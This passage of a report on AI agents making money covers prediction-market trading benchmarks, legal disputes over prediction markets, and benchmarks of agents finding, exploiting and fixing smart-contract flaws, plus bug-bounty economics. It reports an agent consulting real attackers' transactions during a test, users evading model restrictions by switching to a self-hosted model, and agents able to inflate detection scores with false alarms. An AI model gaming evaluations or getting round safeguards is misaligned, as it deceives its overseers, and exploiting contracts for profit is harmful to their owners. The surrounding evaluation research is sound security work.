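| GLM-4.7 | −16.0% | 361 | 30.9% | −0.09% | 95 |
| Grok 4.20 (test version) | −20.0% | 424 | 51.9% | −1.85% | 18 |
| GPT-5.2 | −20.5% | 452 | 48.0% | −0.42% | 127 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −25.9% | 886 | 41.0% | −2.68% | 86 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.5% | 664 | 28.8% | −1.81% | 155 |
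| Grok 4.1 Fast | −30.8% | 129 | 15.4% | 0.00% | 0 |

All six models lost money on Kalshi, 24% on average. Weather contracts made up 71% to 97% of each model's settled positions there, so the experiment mainly tested whether the models could predict the weather better than the market. The models had a basic web search and were probably betting against traders with specialised forecasts.

Grok 4.20 was up 15.5% on 6 February, after 17 days of correct weather and financial predictions. On 11 February, several related positions settled against it at once, and its account fell 9% in about five hours. The 15% limit on each market did not prevent this, because the losses were spread over several markets.

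Zhang and colleagues found no link between how much research a model did and how well it performed. Claude Opus 4.5 used the most computing per decision and did worse than Grok 4.20, which used the least. But with six models, the experiment could have detected only a very strong link. Their conclusion that the quality of research matters more than the quantity is circular, because they judged quality by its correlation with trading results.

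In their view, the accuracy of a model's first prediction matters most. The two models with the lowest win rates finished last, but GLM-4.7 lost the least despite winning only 30.9% of its settled positions. A win rate is hard to interpret without the prices paid, because an agent that pays 60 cents per contract must win 60% of the time to break even, while one that pays 20 cents must win only 20%.

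The average loss of only 1.1% on Polymarket doesn't show that it is easier to make money there, because the two tests were run differently. On Kalshi, every model had to choose from the same 29 series of contracts, while on Polymarket the models could search the whole site and had extra planning tools. The Polymarket test lasted only 28 days, and the models generally traded less, which limits losses regardless of skill. Grok 4.1 Fast made no trades, so its result of zero improved the average.

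The difference between the platforms may also be smaller than Zhang and colleagues suggest. They report an average loss of 22.6% on Kalshi over the same 28 days, but that is hard to reconcile with their other figures. The Kalshi accounts were down 13.8% on average by 14 February and finished down 24%, so they lost only about 12% of their remaining value in the last 23 days.

In a separate test, four newer models bet simulated money for three days in March. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6.02% on Polymarket, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 10.06% there. The simulation filled every order, even when no real trader would have accepted it. Zhang and colleagues say that chance alone could explain differences of about 5%. Gemini's gain was also the best of eight results, since each model had an account on both platforms.

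### Tests with simulated bets

Simulations allow many more bets than a real account can afford. *PolyBench* (Cheng, Liu and Long, 2026) collected 36,165 predictions about Polymarket contracts from seven models, using prices and news from 6 to 12 February 2026. It simulated purchases of up to about $10 against the real order books, with larger stakes when a model was more confident.

Two of the seven models made a profit. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash gained 17.6% on the money it staked and Google's Gemini 3 Flash gained 6.2%, while the other five lost between 9.2% and 25.2%. Every model's average confidence was between 81% and 87%, but the models were right only 43% to 75% of the time. An agent that used these confidence levels in the Kelly rule would stake far too much.

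The two profits are weak evidence of skill. A few bets on unlikely events returned more than 1,000% each and raised the totals. Cheng and colleagues report each model's average return per trade divided by its standard deviation, which was 0.02 for MiMo and 0.01 for Gemini. With at most about 5,100 trades per model, the averages were only about 1.4 and 0.7 standard errors above zero, below the usual threshold of two for statistical significance. The true uncertainty is greater because many contracts concerned the same events.

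Model costs were too small to be the problem. The most expensive model in the test cost $11.50 for 5,097 markets, less than a quarter of a cent each, though an agent that searched the web and checked prices all day would cost far more.

KellyBench rewards careful statistics more than reading. Grady and colleagues simulated the 2023–24 season of English Premier League football. Each model received decades of match results, player statistics and past odds, wrote its own prediction software, and placed bets before every matchday. It then received the new results and could improve its software. The models had to bet at least once per matchday, but could bet as little as a penny.

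Every model lost money on average over five attempts, and only three of 25 attempts ended in profit. GPT-5.4 did best, with an average loss of 8%. Experienced professional bettors helped write a 52-point scale for judging the models' methods. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 26.5%, and giving it more than 30 research papers on sports betting didn't improve its results.

The odds came from bookmakers, whose margin was about 5.3%, so a bettor with no skill would lose around 5% of the money staked, on average. Fees and spreads on a prediction market can be lower. A model could also have kept nearly all its money by making penny bets, but the models generally didn't do this, even after their strategies had stopped working.

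### Profit as a measure of forecasting

A model can forecast well and lose money, or forecast badly and make some. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, argue that profit is therefore a poor measure of forecasting, because it also depends on how much the model stakes and when it buys and sells. They asked models for probabilities instead and scored them with the Brier score,

(*p* − *x*)²,

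where *p* is the forecast and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a model gets the best average score by reporting what it really believes. Subtracting the model's score from the market price's score shows whether the model did better than the market. If the price was 0.60, the forecast was 0.80 and the event happened, the model is ahead by 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12.

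Five models each made about 350 forecasts on popular Polymarket contracts between January and April 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 came first, with an average lead over the market of 0.0049 and a standard error of 0.0036. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were also slightly ahead of the market, while Grok 4.1 and GLM-4.7 were behind it. None of the leads was statistically significant. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that 350 forecasts are enough to detect a lead of 0.02, but that detecting a lead of 0.005 would require more than 5,500.

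GLM-4.7 was the worst forecaster in this study but lost the least money on Kalshi in Prediction Arena. The two studies used different contracts, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but they support the argument that better forecasters don't always make more money.

However, the Brier score can't replace profit as a measure of performance. Suppose again that the price is 0.40, the true probability is 0.50 and the agent's estimate is 0.60. The agent and the market are equally wrong, so they have the same expected Brier score. But a small bet on Yes still gains 25% on average, because the agent's overestimate leads it to buy an underpriced contract. An agent with a slightly better Brier score than the market may also earn nothing after paying the spread and fees.

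The two studies also had conflicting results on which subjects suit language models. Four of the five models in Foresight Arena beat the market on cryptocurrency contracts, whereas Cheng and colleagues found heavy losses on them. Foresight Arena's result comes from only 12 rounds of about seven contracts each, and the models differed between the studies, so these results don't give an owner good reason to choose a speciality.

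All the models in these tests date from early 2026 or earlier. Stronger models may forecast better, but in the futures test described earlier, Claude Fable 5 did not make better trading decisions than a much cheaper model.

### Automated accounts that make money

Some programs make money on prediction markets. According to Dagens PS, Galaxy Research published an analysis of 2.9 million Polymarket accounts on 1 October 2026. The analysis found that accounts that traded faster than a person can click had earned $246.8 million. Ordinary accounts had lost $338.9 million in total, and 69.2% of them had lost money.

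A tiny group of apparent bots made most of the winners' profits on Polymarket, according to an April 2026 Bloomberg analysis carried by The Edge Singapore. BeInCrypto's *100,000 Polymarket Accounts Booked Four-Figure Losses Since 2025, Bloomberg Finds* reports that bots made up 5% of accounts and 75% of trading. In the November 2026 US midterm elections, 819 accounts took 91% of the winnings from bets on congressional races, according to The Straits Times' *Most winnings on Polymarket midterm bets went to top 1% of bettors*. Many of these accounts were automated or belonged to professionals.

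None of these sources shows that a language model made the decisions. The researchers identified bots by signs such as speed, volume and round-the-clock activity, which are equally typical of fixed-rule programs. Fast programs also don't need much forecasting to profit. If Yes costs 40 cents and No costs 58 cents, a program can buy both for 98 cents and is certain to receive $1. It can also buy from people who left old offers in the order book after the news changed. One human trader told the Financial Times that much of his roughly $750,000 had come from such offers.

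Language models seem poor at recognising arbitrage in prediction markets. In PolyBench, six of the seven models lost money on the bets they had labelled as arbitrage, two of them more than 30%. Real arbitrage can't lose that much, so the models had probably misunderstood what they were buying. An agent could instead write a conventional program to look for price gaps, but it would face established competitors, as in other arbitrage.

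The totals also don't show how many bots lose money or what they cost to run. CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds* gives a similar figure for Kalshi, where traders classed as "institutional" won $210 million between 1 January and 11 August. Kalshi says this group includes many individuals who trade through their own companies.

### Thin markets and inside information

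An agent with a real advantage may not be able to use it on large bets. In PolyBench, the two profitable models' returns held up when the base stake was $100 or less but fell sharply as it approached $1,000, because larger orders used up the cheapest contracts. Gemini's advantage disappeared first. A return of 6.2% on a $10 bet is 62 cents, so an agent that can place only small bets needs many of them to pay its running costs.

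Simulations can also exaggerate how easy it is to complete a trade. In Prediction Arena, the exchange frequently rejected the models' real orders because nobody was offering contracts at the specified price.

An agent also risks betting against someone who already knows the answer. Suppose a Yes contract pays $1 if a military strike happens this week, and the agent offers to sell some at 10 cents each. If an officer who has seen the orders for the strike buys them, the agent will lose 90 cents per contract. Reading more news wouldn't have helped, since the information wasn't public.

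Agents that bet on Polymarket may be trading against insiders. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026) identified 152 suspicious accounts among those betting on unlikely military events. Sen's *Polymarket faces fresh insider trading scrutiny* (2026) reports that these accounts allegedly made $8 million. Repeatedly winning long-shot bets does not prove that a bettor had secret information, but an agent would be wise to avoid markets where a few people control or know the outcome.

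The agent could also find inside information itself, as in the earlier example of an owner's email. US commodities law bans trading on confidential information obtained or used in breach of a duty, so an owner should not give the betting agent access to private documents.

### Location bans and US law

The Netherlands, Portugal, Italy, Belgium, France and Spain block Polymarket's website, according to Dagens PS. *What We Learned About Robinhood And Prediction Markets In Q3 Earnings* (Gouker, 2026) notes that the main platform is also off limits to people in the United States, and that the CFTC has reportedly reopened an investigation into whether Americans use it anyway. Blockchains don't record where users live, so these blocks work mainly through websites and terms of use. An agent on a server abroad might never encounter one, but its owner could still be breaking the law at home and needs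 to check the rules before giving the agent access.

In the United States, the main dispute is whether federal or state law governs the exchanges. The Commodity Exchange Act gives the CFTC exclusive authority over swaps on the exchanges it licenses. Swaps are a broad class of financial contract, including some whose payment depends on an event with economic consequences. Kalshi argues that its contracts are swaps and that state gambling laws therefore can't apply. The states reply that a contract on a football match is gambling, even when an exchange sells it.

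Federal rules don't settle the question. National Law Review's *Prediction Markets Overview* explains that a CFTC regulation generally bars contracts that involve "gaming" but doesn't define the word. An exchange can also list a new contract without the CFTC's approval by certifying that the contract complies with the rules.

Appeals courts have disagreed. The Third Circuit sided with Kalshi against New Jersey in April 2026, while the Ninth Circuit sided with Nevada in August. In November, the Fourth Circuit allowed Maryland to enforce its sports betting laws, though its three judges each wrote a separate opinion. One thought state law could apply even if the contracts were swaps, another thought sports contracts weren't swaps, and the dissenting judge thought they were. UA.News' *US court allows Maryland to apply gambling law to Kalshi platform* counts three defeats and one victory for prediction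 markets overall.

The Supreme Court may have to decide, as New Jersey asked it to on 2 September. Vladeck (2026), in *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess*, counted three pending petitions by 9 November. The CFTC has sued 12 states to defend its authority. In October, it proposed a rule that would formally classify event contracts as swaps, according to ReadWrite's *California sues Kalshi, using Ninth Circuit losses against its sports contracts*.

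Most of these cases target the exchanges rather than their customers, but a customer can lose access at short notice. Utah brought 14 criminal charges against Kalshi and its founders in October. Prosecutors moved to drop the charges in November after Kalshi stopped trading in the state, but could file them again if it returns (Inquisitr, *Utah seeks to dismiss 14 gambling charges against Kalshi and its founders*, 2026). California has since sued to ban Kalshi's sports contracts in California. In New York, Kalshi agreed to block users under 21 from sports contracts while a case continues (Setty, *Judge Bars Kalshi Sports Trades For New Yorkers Under 21*, 2026).

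Sports contracts are at the centre of the dispute and make up a large part of the business. Gouker reports that they accounted for about 70% of event-contract trading through the brokerage Robinhood in the third quarter of 2026. Other subjects face separate restrictions. In mid-November, the CFTC suspended the certification of contracts on what President Trump will say, which it considers easy to manipulate. The Senate has also passed a bill, not yet law, that would stop CFTC-registered exchanges from offering contracts on war, terrorism or assassination.

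## Finding bugs in smart contracts

Finding bugs in smart contracts consists largely of reading code on which a great deal of money depends. An agent that suspects a flaw can often test it within minutes on a private copy of the contract, whereas an agent that bets on an event may wait weeks to learn whether it was right.

An agent can lawfully earn money by finding bugs if a contract's owner pays for an audit or offers a reward for reports, but using a bug to take the funds may be a crime. Much of the research still measures how much an agent could have stolen, because that is easier to calculate than the value of a bug report.

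### Why contracts suit automated auditing

Developers usually publish a contract's source code on a block explorer, a website for looking up blockchain records. The explorer checks that the code matches the program on the ledger, so users can see what they are trusting with their money. But an attacker's agent can read the same code, and it can go through thousands of contracts. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input* that publication was safer when attackers had to rely on human experts, who could rarely justify much work on any one contract.

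The harm a bug could do is easier to estimate in a smart contract than in software such as an email program, because the ledger shows roughly how much money a thief could take from the contract.

Testing is unusually reliable too, because every node gets the same result from the same starting state and transactions. An auditor can therefore copy the state of a blockchain at a chosen block, including all balances and prices, and run transactions on the copy without affecting anyone's funds.

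Bugs in smart contracts are harder to fix than bugs in most software because a contract's code normally can't change once it is on the ledger. Some developers plan for this by having users interact with a proxy, a small contract that forwards requests to code the developer can replace. Many contract owners are anonymous, so someone who wants to report a bug may have nobody to tell.

Huang, Ji and their co-authors tested spreading a contract over several addresses to make mass scanning harder without hiding the code. Across 387 contracts with known flaws, three agents correctly explained the flaw in 23.5% of cases with the normal arrangement and 6.6% when the contracts were spread out. The owner can give hired auditors a map of the addresses, but the method would also slow down well-meaning independent researchers.

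### Common kinds of flaw

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CyberChainBench*, sorted 541 real attacks from 2020 to 2026 by what was wrong with the code.

| Kind of flaw | What is wrong | Share of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting error | The contract's own arithmetic or record-keeping is incorrect | 32% |
| Price manipulation | The contract relies on a price that a trader can briefly distort | 23% |
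| Access control | Outsiders can use a function meant only for the owner | 18% |
| Input validation | The contract accepts an address, signature or other input without checking it properly | 17% |
| Reentrancy | The contract hands control to another program before updating its own records | 9% |

A small error can be very expensive. In November 2025, an attacker took more than $120 million from the exchange Balancer because its code rounded some amounts in the wrong direction. Such losses are unusual, though. The median attack in the collection earned $49,000, while a few very large ones raised the mean to $2.1 million.

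### An authorised audit

First, the owner tells the agent which contracts and versions to examine, what counts as a flaw and whom to notify. The owner also restricts all testing to a private copy of the contracts.

The agent reads the code and its documentation and looks for properties that must always hold. For example, a lending contract must never owe depositors more than its cash and loans are worth.

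Next, the agent turns each suspicion into a hypothesis that a test could disprove. *The triage is the product* (Baxevanis, 2026) describes how the Ethereum Foundation's security team does this. The agent has to name a part of the program that an attacker can reach, the property that should hold, how it might fail and the result that would prove the failure. "The withdrawal code looks risky" is too vague. For the lending contract, the hypothesis might be that rounding lets a depositor withdraw slightly more than they own, and the proof would be a shortfall in the contract's accounts.

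The agent writes a test and runs it on the copy. The Ethereum team counts a failure as a finding only once someone else can reproduce it by running the test. Even then, the test may be misleading. The agent may start it from a situation that no real user could create, or produce a crash that occurs only in a developer's version of the software. In mathematical verification, the agent may prove a statement that would be true whatever the code did. A separate check therefore covers whether an attacker could reach the flaw in normal use and how the cost of an attack compares with the damage.

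If the finding holds up, the agent writes a report and attaches the test, and a person decides whether the bug is real, new and serious. The owner then changes the code, after which the original test should no longer produce the failure and ordinary transactions should still work. If the owner can't change the contract, they may have to pause it or ask users to move their money to a new one.

The Ethereum team's agents found real bugs this way, including one in networking software that would have let an attacker crash a node remotely. But Baxevanis writes that checking candidate bugs took far more work than finding them. The agents were poor at finding flaws that appear only after a series of individually valid steps, so the team had the agents suggest sequences for a conventional testing program to run.

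### SCONE-bench

In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues published SCONE-bench, a test of how well agents can find and exploit flaws in contracts. They worked with the AI company Anthropic and the research training programme MATS. The test uses 405 contracts that thieves exploited between 2020 and 2025, taken from DeFiHackLabs, a public collection of past attacks.

For each contract, the agent received the source code, some information about balances and exchanges, and a copy of the blockchain. It had an hour to write a program that would make a profit of at least 0.1 ETH or BNB. It started with a million ETH or BNB, so it never lacked capital. Ten models each had eight attempts at every contract, and together they exploited 207 contracts (51%) for a simulated $550.1 million.

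The models may have read about many of these attacks during training. A stricter test covered 34 contracts that thieves attacked after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of these, for up to $4.6 million. Two of the 19 made up 92% of that value, so the other 17 averaged less than $22,000 each.

Claude Opus 4.5 took $3.7 million, $3.5 million of it from a single contract. GPT-5 exploited the same flaw but took only $1.12 million. Opus took more partly because it looked for every place where the flaw applied. Xiao and colleagues found that the amount taken depended mainly on how much money the contract held and had no meaningful link to the complexity of the attack.

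These totals can't show whether searching for flaws is profitable, because every contract in the test had one. In a real search, an agent also has to pay to read all the contracts that have no flaws.

### The cost of a search

Xiao and colleagues therefore ran a second test on contracts with no known flaws. They started with 9.4 million contracts created on BNB Smart Chain between April and October 2025 and kept the 2,849 tokens that had published source code, recent trading and at least $1,000 available on exchanges. On 3 October, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 examined each of these once in simulation. Both models found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total.

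In one contract, a function meant only to estimate a holder's rewards actually credited the holder with tokens. The simulated attack on it earned about $2,500. The other contract let anyone claim certain trading fees if a token's creator hadn't named a recipient.

GPT-5 was the cheaper model, at an average of $1.22 per contract and $3,476 in total. This would have left a thief with $218. The result depends on both finds:

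| | Both flaws | Only the larger | Only the smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated takings | $3,694 | about $2,500 | about $1,190 |
| Model costs | $3,476 | $3,476 | $3,476 |
| Result | $218 | about −$980 | about −$2,280 |

In general, a search breaks even when

chance of a find per contract × average value of a find = cost per contract.

If scanning a contract costs $1.22 and each find earns $1,847, the agent needs one find in every 1,514 contracts to break even. GPT-5 found one in every 1,425, only slightly better. If sets of this size contain two findable flaws on average, a scan would by chance find one or none, and lose money, about 41% of the time.

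An honest finder would probably have lost the whole $3,476 spent on the search. The developers of the first contract didn't reply to messages, and the researchers found no way to contact the developer of the second. An anonymous volunteer later rescued the money in the first contract and returned it to its owners. A thief took about $1,000 from the second contract four days after the agent found the flaw.

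Searches should become cheaper. Over four generations of Claude models, the amount of text a model had to process for a successful attack fell by roughly two-thirds. But that figure covers only successes, and most of the scan's cost came from contracts where the agent found nothing. An operator could save more by first using a simple program to discard unpromising contracts. However, competitors can make the same savings, and each flaw can be exploited for profit only once.

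### EVMbench

On 18 February 2026, OpenAI and the cryptocurrency investment firm Paradigm released EVMbench, which has separate tests of how well AI agents find, fix and exploit flaws in smart contracts. Most of the flaws come from public contests in which human auditors competed to find them. Cantina's *EVMbench is a line in the sand for onchain security* lists the number of flaws in each test and the best scores at launch.

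| Task | Flaws | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | 120 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.6% |
| Fixing | 45 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 41.5% |
| Exploiting | 24 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 72.2% |

OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) now lists 117 flaws and an exploit score of 71.0%. According to Paradigm's *Introducing EVMbench*, the best models could exploit less than 20% of the most serious flaws when work on the test began.

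Hints about a flaw's location raised the exploit rate from 63% to 96% and the repair rate from 39% to 94%, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*. The researchers concluded that finding the flaw is the main difficulty. The table alone couldn't show this, because the 24 flaws in the exploit test were a selected subset.

OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits contracts and publishes widely used contract code, found that at least four of the listed high-severity flaws can't be exploited. One supposed attack required a number to wrap around when it fell below zero, but the version of the programming language used cancels the transaction instead. Another depended on cancelling the same order twice, which the contract prevents. OpenZeppelin has a commercial interest in the subject, but anyone can check these objections against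 the code.

Four flaws out of 120 is only 3.3%, too few to change the overall results, but many models' scores differ by less than that. OpenZeppelin also reviewed only part of the collection, so there may be more errors. Its other objection affects far more of the results, because most of the audit reports were public before the models' training data ended, so a high score may partly reflect memory.

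Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, tried to remove this advantage by collecting 22 real attacks that took place after the release of every model they tested. Claude Opus 4.6 found 13 of the 20 flaws it was graded on (65%). All or nearly all the agents found six of the flaws, mostly simple errors within one function, but none found the four hardest.

Five agents then had up to six hours to attack each contract profitably on a copy of the blockchain. None of the 110 attempts succeeded. The agents spent most of their time reading code, gave up after failed transactions, or couldn't combine the necessary steps.

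### CyberChainBench

CyberChainBench gives a broader comparison because it applies all three tasks to contracts that thieves have attacked. The agent had 30 minutes and access to historical blockchain data for each task.

In the finding task, the agent received a contract's address and had to name the kind of flaw and the function that needed fixing. In the exploit task, it received both answers, and its score was its profit as a share of the real attacker's. In the repair task, it could also study the original attack. A repair counted only if it stopped that attack and past legitimate transactions still worked.

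| Model | Finding | Exploiting | Fixing | Model cost per case, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 37.5% | 43.7% | 23.4% | $1.30, $2.39, $2.31 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 33.8% | 42.3% | 21.3% | $0.59, $4.45, $4.92 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.6% | 36.6% | 7.4% | $0.05, $0.37, $0.59 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.2% | 20.2% | 1.1% | $1.77, $14.92, $21.86 |

Spending more didn't reliably improve results. In the exploit task, DeepSeek V4 Pro did much better than Gemini 3.1 Pro at about a fortieth of the cost.

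The flaws behind older attacks were easier to identify. Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.3% of the flaws from attacks before 2025 but only 20.9% of the later ones, while its exploit score fell only from 44.9% to 38.8%. Huang, Jiang and their co-authors suggest that the models' training data included accounts of the older attacks, which would help more with naming a flaw than with writing a working exploit. They treat every attack from 2025 onwards as later than the training data, but some may not be, since OpenZeppelin says that the training data of the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 ran until May 2025.

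### From finding to exploiting and fixing

The results of these studies seem to conflict on whether bugs are harder to find or to exploit, but the agents got different amounts of help. EVMbench used a clean test blockchain and a selected set of flaws. Peng and colleagues made the agents work out the surrounding contracts and obtain the tokens they needed. SCONE-bench allowed eight attempts and supplied a million ether or BNB. Claude Opus 4.5 exploited 13 of 20 recent contracts in SCONE-bench, while its successor exploited none of the 22 in Peng's study, so the set-up probably explains much of the difference.

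*Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?*, from a16z crypto, describes a test of GPT-5.4 on 20 past cases of price manipulation. The agent first succeeded in 10, but it had looked up the real attackers' transactions and used them as a guide. With that information blocked, it succeeded in only two (10%), according to MPost's *When AI Agent Finds The Bug But Can't Break The System*. Written guidance on such attacks raised the rate to 70%, although the researchers had based the guidance on the same 20 cases.

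Even when the agent failed, it had always found the flaw. Understanding the code is enough to recognise that someone can distort a price, but profiting from the distortion also requires working out whether the gain will exceed the fees and slippage.

This gap may be closing. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) ran an updated SCONE-bench on 12 contracts with flaws reported after the models' training data ended. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12 within eight attempts each, for a simulated $35 million, about 75% more than the next-best model. Anthropic tested its own models on a benchmark it had helped develop, and 12 contracts is a small sample, but the result is strong evidence that agents can carry out complex attacks. The newest models in these comparisons date from spring 2026, and later ones may do better.

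Fixing a bug is difficult because the repair has to stop the attack without breaking anything else, whereas an attack has to work only once. A contract that rejects every request would block attacks, but customers couldn't use it. In CyberChainBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro's repairs blocked 98.9% of the attacks, but only 1.1% also let ordinary transactions through. GPT-5.5 blocked only 47.9% of the attacks, but about half of those repairs preserved normal use.

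The repair scores also cover only the 94 contracts for which the researchers could test a replacement. The owners of most of the other 447 couldn't have changed the code.

### False alarms

A high detection score can hide a large number of mistakes. Precision is the share of reported flaws that are real, and the cost of each real flaw is

(model cost per report + checking cost per report) / precision.

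Suppose a report costs $2 for a model to produce and $50 of an expert's time to check. Finding each real flaw then costs $1,040 if 5% of reports describe real flaws, and about $60 if 86% do. Checking accounts for about 96% of the cost in both cases.

The two precision figures come from projects that are not comparable. *The Deception Delta* (2026) cites an early study of 52 exploited contracts in which GPT-4 and Claude identified about 40% of the flaws, but fewer than 5% of their reports were correct. Baxevanis describes an Anthropic project in which an agent looked for bugs in ordinary Python software. The agent produced about a thousand reports, and ranking and expert review narrowed these to a top group, of which about 86% were correct.

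EVMbench doesn't penalise false alarms, because its graders can't distinguish false reports from real flaws that the human auditors missed. Peng and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their own test. An agent could therefore improve its detection score by reporting everything faintly suspicious.

An agent can rule out most false alarms about theft by running the attack on a copy of the contract and checking whether its own balance rises. But this test would miss a flaw that freezes customers' money without enriching anyone.

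Bug reports that are easy to produce have already created more work for the people who receive them. HackenProof, a platform that collects bug reports for cryptocurrency projects, received about 6,100 a month in the third quarter of 2026, 2.4 times as many as in December 2025. It now uses AI to sort 70% of them without human help, according to Ng's *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports*.

### The Bitcoin Red Team

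Around the end of July 2026, 16 volunteers calling themselves the Bitcoin Red Team used AI models to search 390 open-source projects related to Bitcoin. In about 27 hours they produced 4,962 findings, of which they rated 85 critical and 635 high-severity. Unchained's *Volunteer red team says AI audit turned up 85 critical bugs* quotes the organiser, a developer known as Calle, calling the situation "extremely bad". The projects were mostly wallets, software libraries and payment tools rather than smart contracts, but the exercise shows how quickly agents can produce findings across a large amount of code.

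The total counts suspected flaws. Even if all 16 people worked the whole time, they had a little over five minutes per finding, including time spent running the agents. BTC-ECHO's *Alles ist kaputt, Bitcoin brennt* says that people reviewed suspicious findings before sending them to developers, but few of those reviews can have been thorough.

By mid-August, Calle said that developers had confirmed many critical and serious flaws. The group hadn't published the number or the technical details, so the share of its findings that were real is unknown.

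Paul Miller, who maintains cryptographic software used in Bitcoin and Ethereum projects, tried seven models on five of the reported flaws. Qwen 3.8 got stuck, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable refused the work on safety grounds. Of the four that finished, Grok 4.6 matched Miller's assessment of how serious the flaws were, and the other three overstated it. iProUP's *Agentes de IA fueron probados contra vulnerabilidades de Bitcoin* gives the cost as $4.70 for Grok and $0.30 for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

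Such refusals can keep an ordinary operator from matching the results of published tests. CyberChainBench used special access programmes to switch off the models' safety filters where possible. The Red Team repeatedly ran into OpenAI's restrictions and turned to Kimi K3, a Chinese model that it could run on its own computers.

The flood of reports has also changed how developers handle real flaws. Bitcoin Core, the main software for running a Bitcoin node, used to keep many medium- and high-severity flaws secret while users upgraded, sometimes for a year or more. According to the newsletter In Bitcoin We Trust, it ended this practice on 22 October 2026 for flaws that are easy to find with a language model. It will now release fixes for all supported versions and publish a warning immediately, because it assumes attackers can find the same flaws.

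## Getting paid for a bug without stealing

A thief who exploits a flaw in a contract takes the money directly, usually within seconds. An agent that reports the flaw has to wait for a person to read the report, agree that the flaw is serious and send the money. The agent usually gets paid only if the contract's owner has promised a bug bounty, a reward for privately reporting a security flaw. Many cryptocurrency projects run their bounties through platforms such as Immunefi and HackenProof, which receive the reports and help judge them. HackerOne does the same for software of all kinds.

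### From finding to payment

The Ethereum Foundation pays up to $2,000 for a low-severity flaw in Ethereum's core software and up to $1 million for a critical one. It also publishes instructions for AI agents that help with reports.

The agent first has to check that the programme covers the flaw. The foundation's list includes the main programs for running a node and the compilers that turn source code into contracts. It excludes websites and other people's token contracts. If an agent finds a bug in a token, it has to look for a bounty from that token's developer, who may not offer one.

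The agent then has to prove the flaw without touching the public network. For most flaws, the foundation wants a demonstration on a small private network or a repeatable test of Ethereum's transaction rules. It rejects unit tests, which run one piece of code in isolation, because other parts of a real network might stop the attack. It also rejects demonstrations that start from an impossible situation, such as a network with no validators.

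The sender must destroy a small amount of ether to open the submission form, and the Ethereum Foundation doesn't refund it. The report then goes to the foundation in encrypted form. Anyone who publishes the flaw or tells other people without permission loses the reward. The foundation doesn't reply to reports that lack proof or fall outside the programme, and it aims to answer the rest within seven working days.

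If the reviewers can reproduce the flaw, they decide how serious it is and how much to pay. The foundation accepts anonymous reports but pays only people who prove their identity and are not under sanctions. An agent has no legal identity to prove, so its owner has to make the claim and pay any tax. The foundation pays in ether or a stablecoin and can send the money straight to the agent's wallet.

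Payment may be slow even after a bug report is accepted. In September 2025, a researcher reported a flaw in Superfluid, a service for continuous payments, that could have let an attacker drain all the assets backing its tokens. Superfluid's bounty programme had promised 200,000 USDC for a critical flaw. Its *Disclosure of Immunefi Bug Bounty Report of September 3rd, 2025* describes a preliminary agreement to pay 60,000 to 80,000 USDC at first and spread much of the rest over at least a year. Superfluid also asked its partners to donate towards the reward.

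### Bounties, contests and paid audits

A bounty normally stays open indefinitely and rewards only the first person to report a flaw. The finder has to trust the project's word on whether anyone else reported it first, though some programmes limit this risk. The Immunefi rules for Firedancer, software for running Solana nodes, require the project to show evidence before it rejects a report as a duplicate.

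In an audit contest, a project sets aside a pool of money and invites anyone to examine its code for a limited time. Immunefi (2026) ran one for the Base network from 21 April to 4 May, with a pool of up to $250,000. A contest may also reward duplicate reports. One Firedancer contest, described in Immunefi's *Audit Comp*, rewarded every report of a bug that arrived before the fix became public.

However, the advertised pool may be much larger than the amount paid out. The security firm Zellic said in 2025 that its contest platform, Code4rena, normally refunded 96% of the pool if nobody found a high- or medium-severity flaw. Code4rena has since announced that it will close, and Immunefi is taking on its customers and researchers, according to AMBCrypto's *Immunefi takes over Code4rena's 'wardens'*.

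A paid audit is the finder's most certain income, because the client agrees a fee in advance and owes it even if the code has no flaws. Zellic wrote in October 2025 that some auditors charged thousands or tens of thousands of dollars for small, simple reviews and did worse than the leading language models. Zellic sells an AI tool that competes with those auditors, so it has a reason to criticise them. An agent could charge less, but clients also pay for an auditor's reputation, which a new agent doesn't have.

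| Arrangement | What earns money | Main risk for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty | Being first to report a flaw that the programme covers | Spending money on a search and finding nothing, or finding a duplicate |
| Contest | A share of a fixed pool for accepted flaws | Many competitors, and sometimes a pool that shrinks |
| Paid audit | Completing the agreed review | Failing to win clients |

The Block's *Crypto lost $110 million to hacks in July amid rising bug bounty activity* (2026) reports Immunefi's comparison of contests with audits by well-known firms. The average contest found 6.2 serious bugs and the average audit 1.5. Each critical bug cost the project an average of $6,548 in a contest and about $66,000 in an audit. Immunefi sells contests, and the comparison covers 58 contests but 1,178 audits, which may have examined very different code. If the figures are even roughly right,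 projects pay much less per critical bug in contests, which makes it harder for finders to live on the prizes.

### What Immunefi pays

Immunefi counted 46 confirmed critical flaws in October 2026, and researchers received $733,070 for critical bugs. That averages about $15,900 per flaw if the payments were for those same flaws, but some rewards may be paid in a later month.

That month, 300 researchers received a total of $1,217,083. Dividing this by the 46 critical flaws gives about $26,500 each, which overstates the average payment for a critical flaw because the total includes payments for less serious bugs. Paid researchers received about $4,060 each on average. This is a figure per person, not per report, and it excludes everyone who submitted reports and earned nothing.

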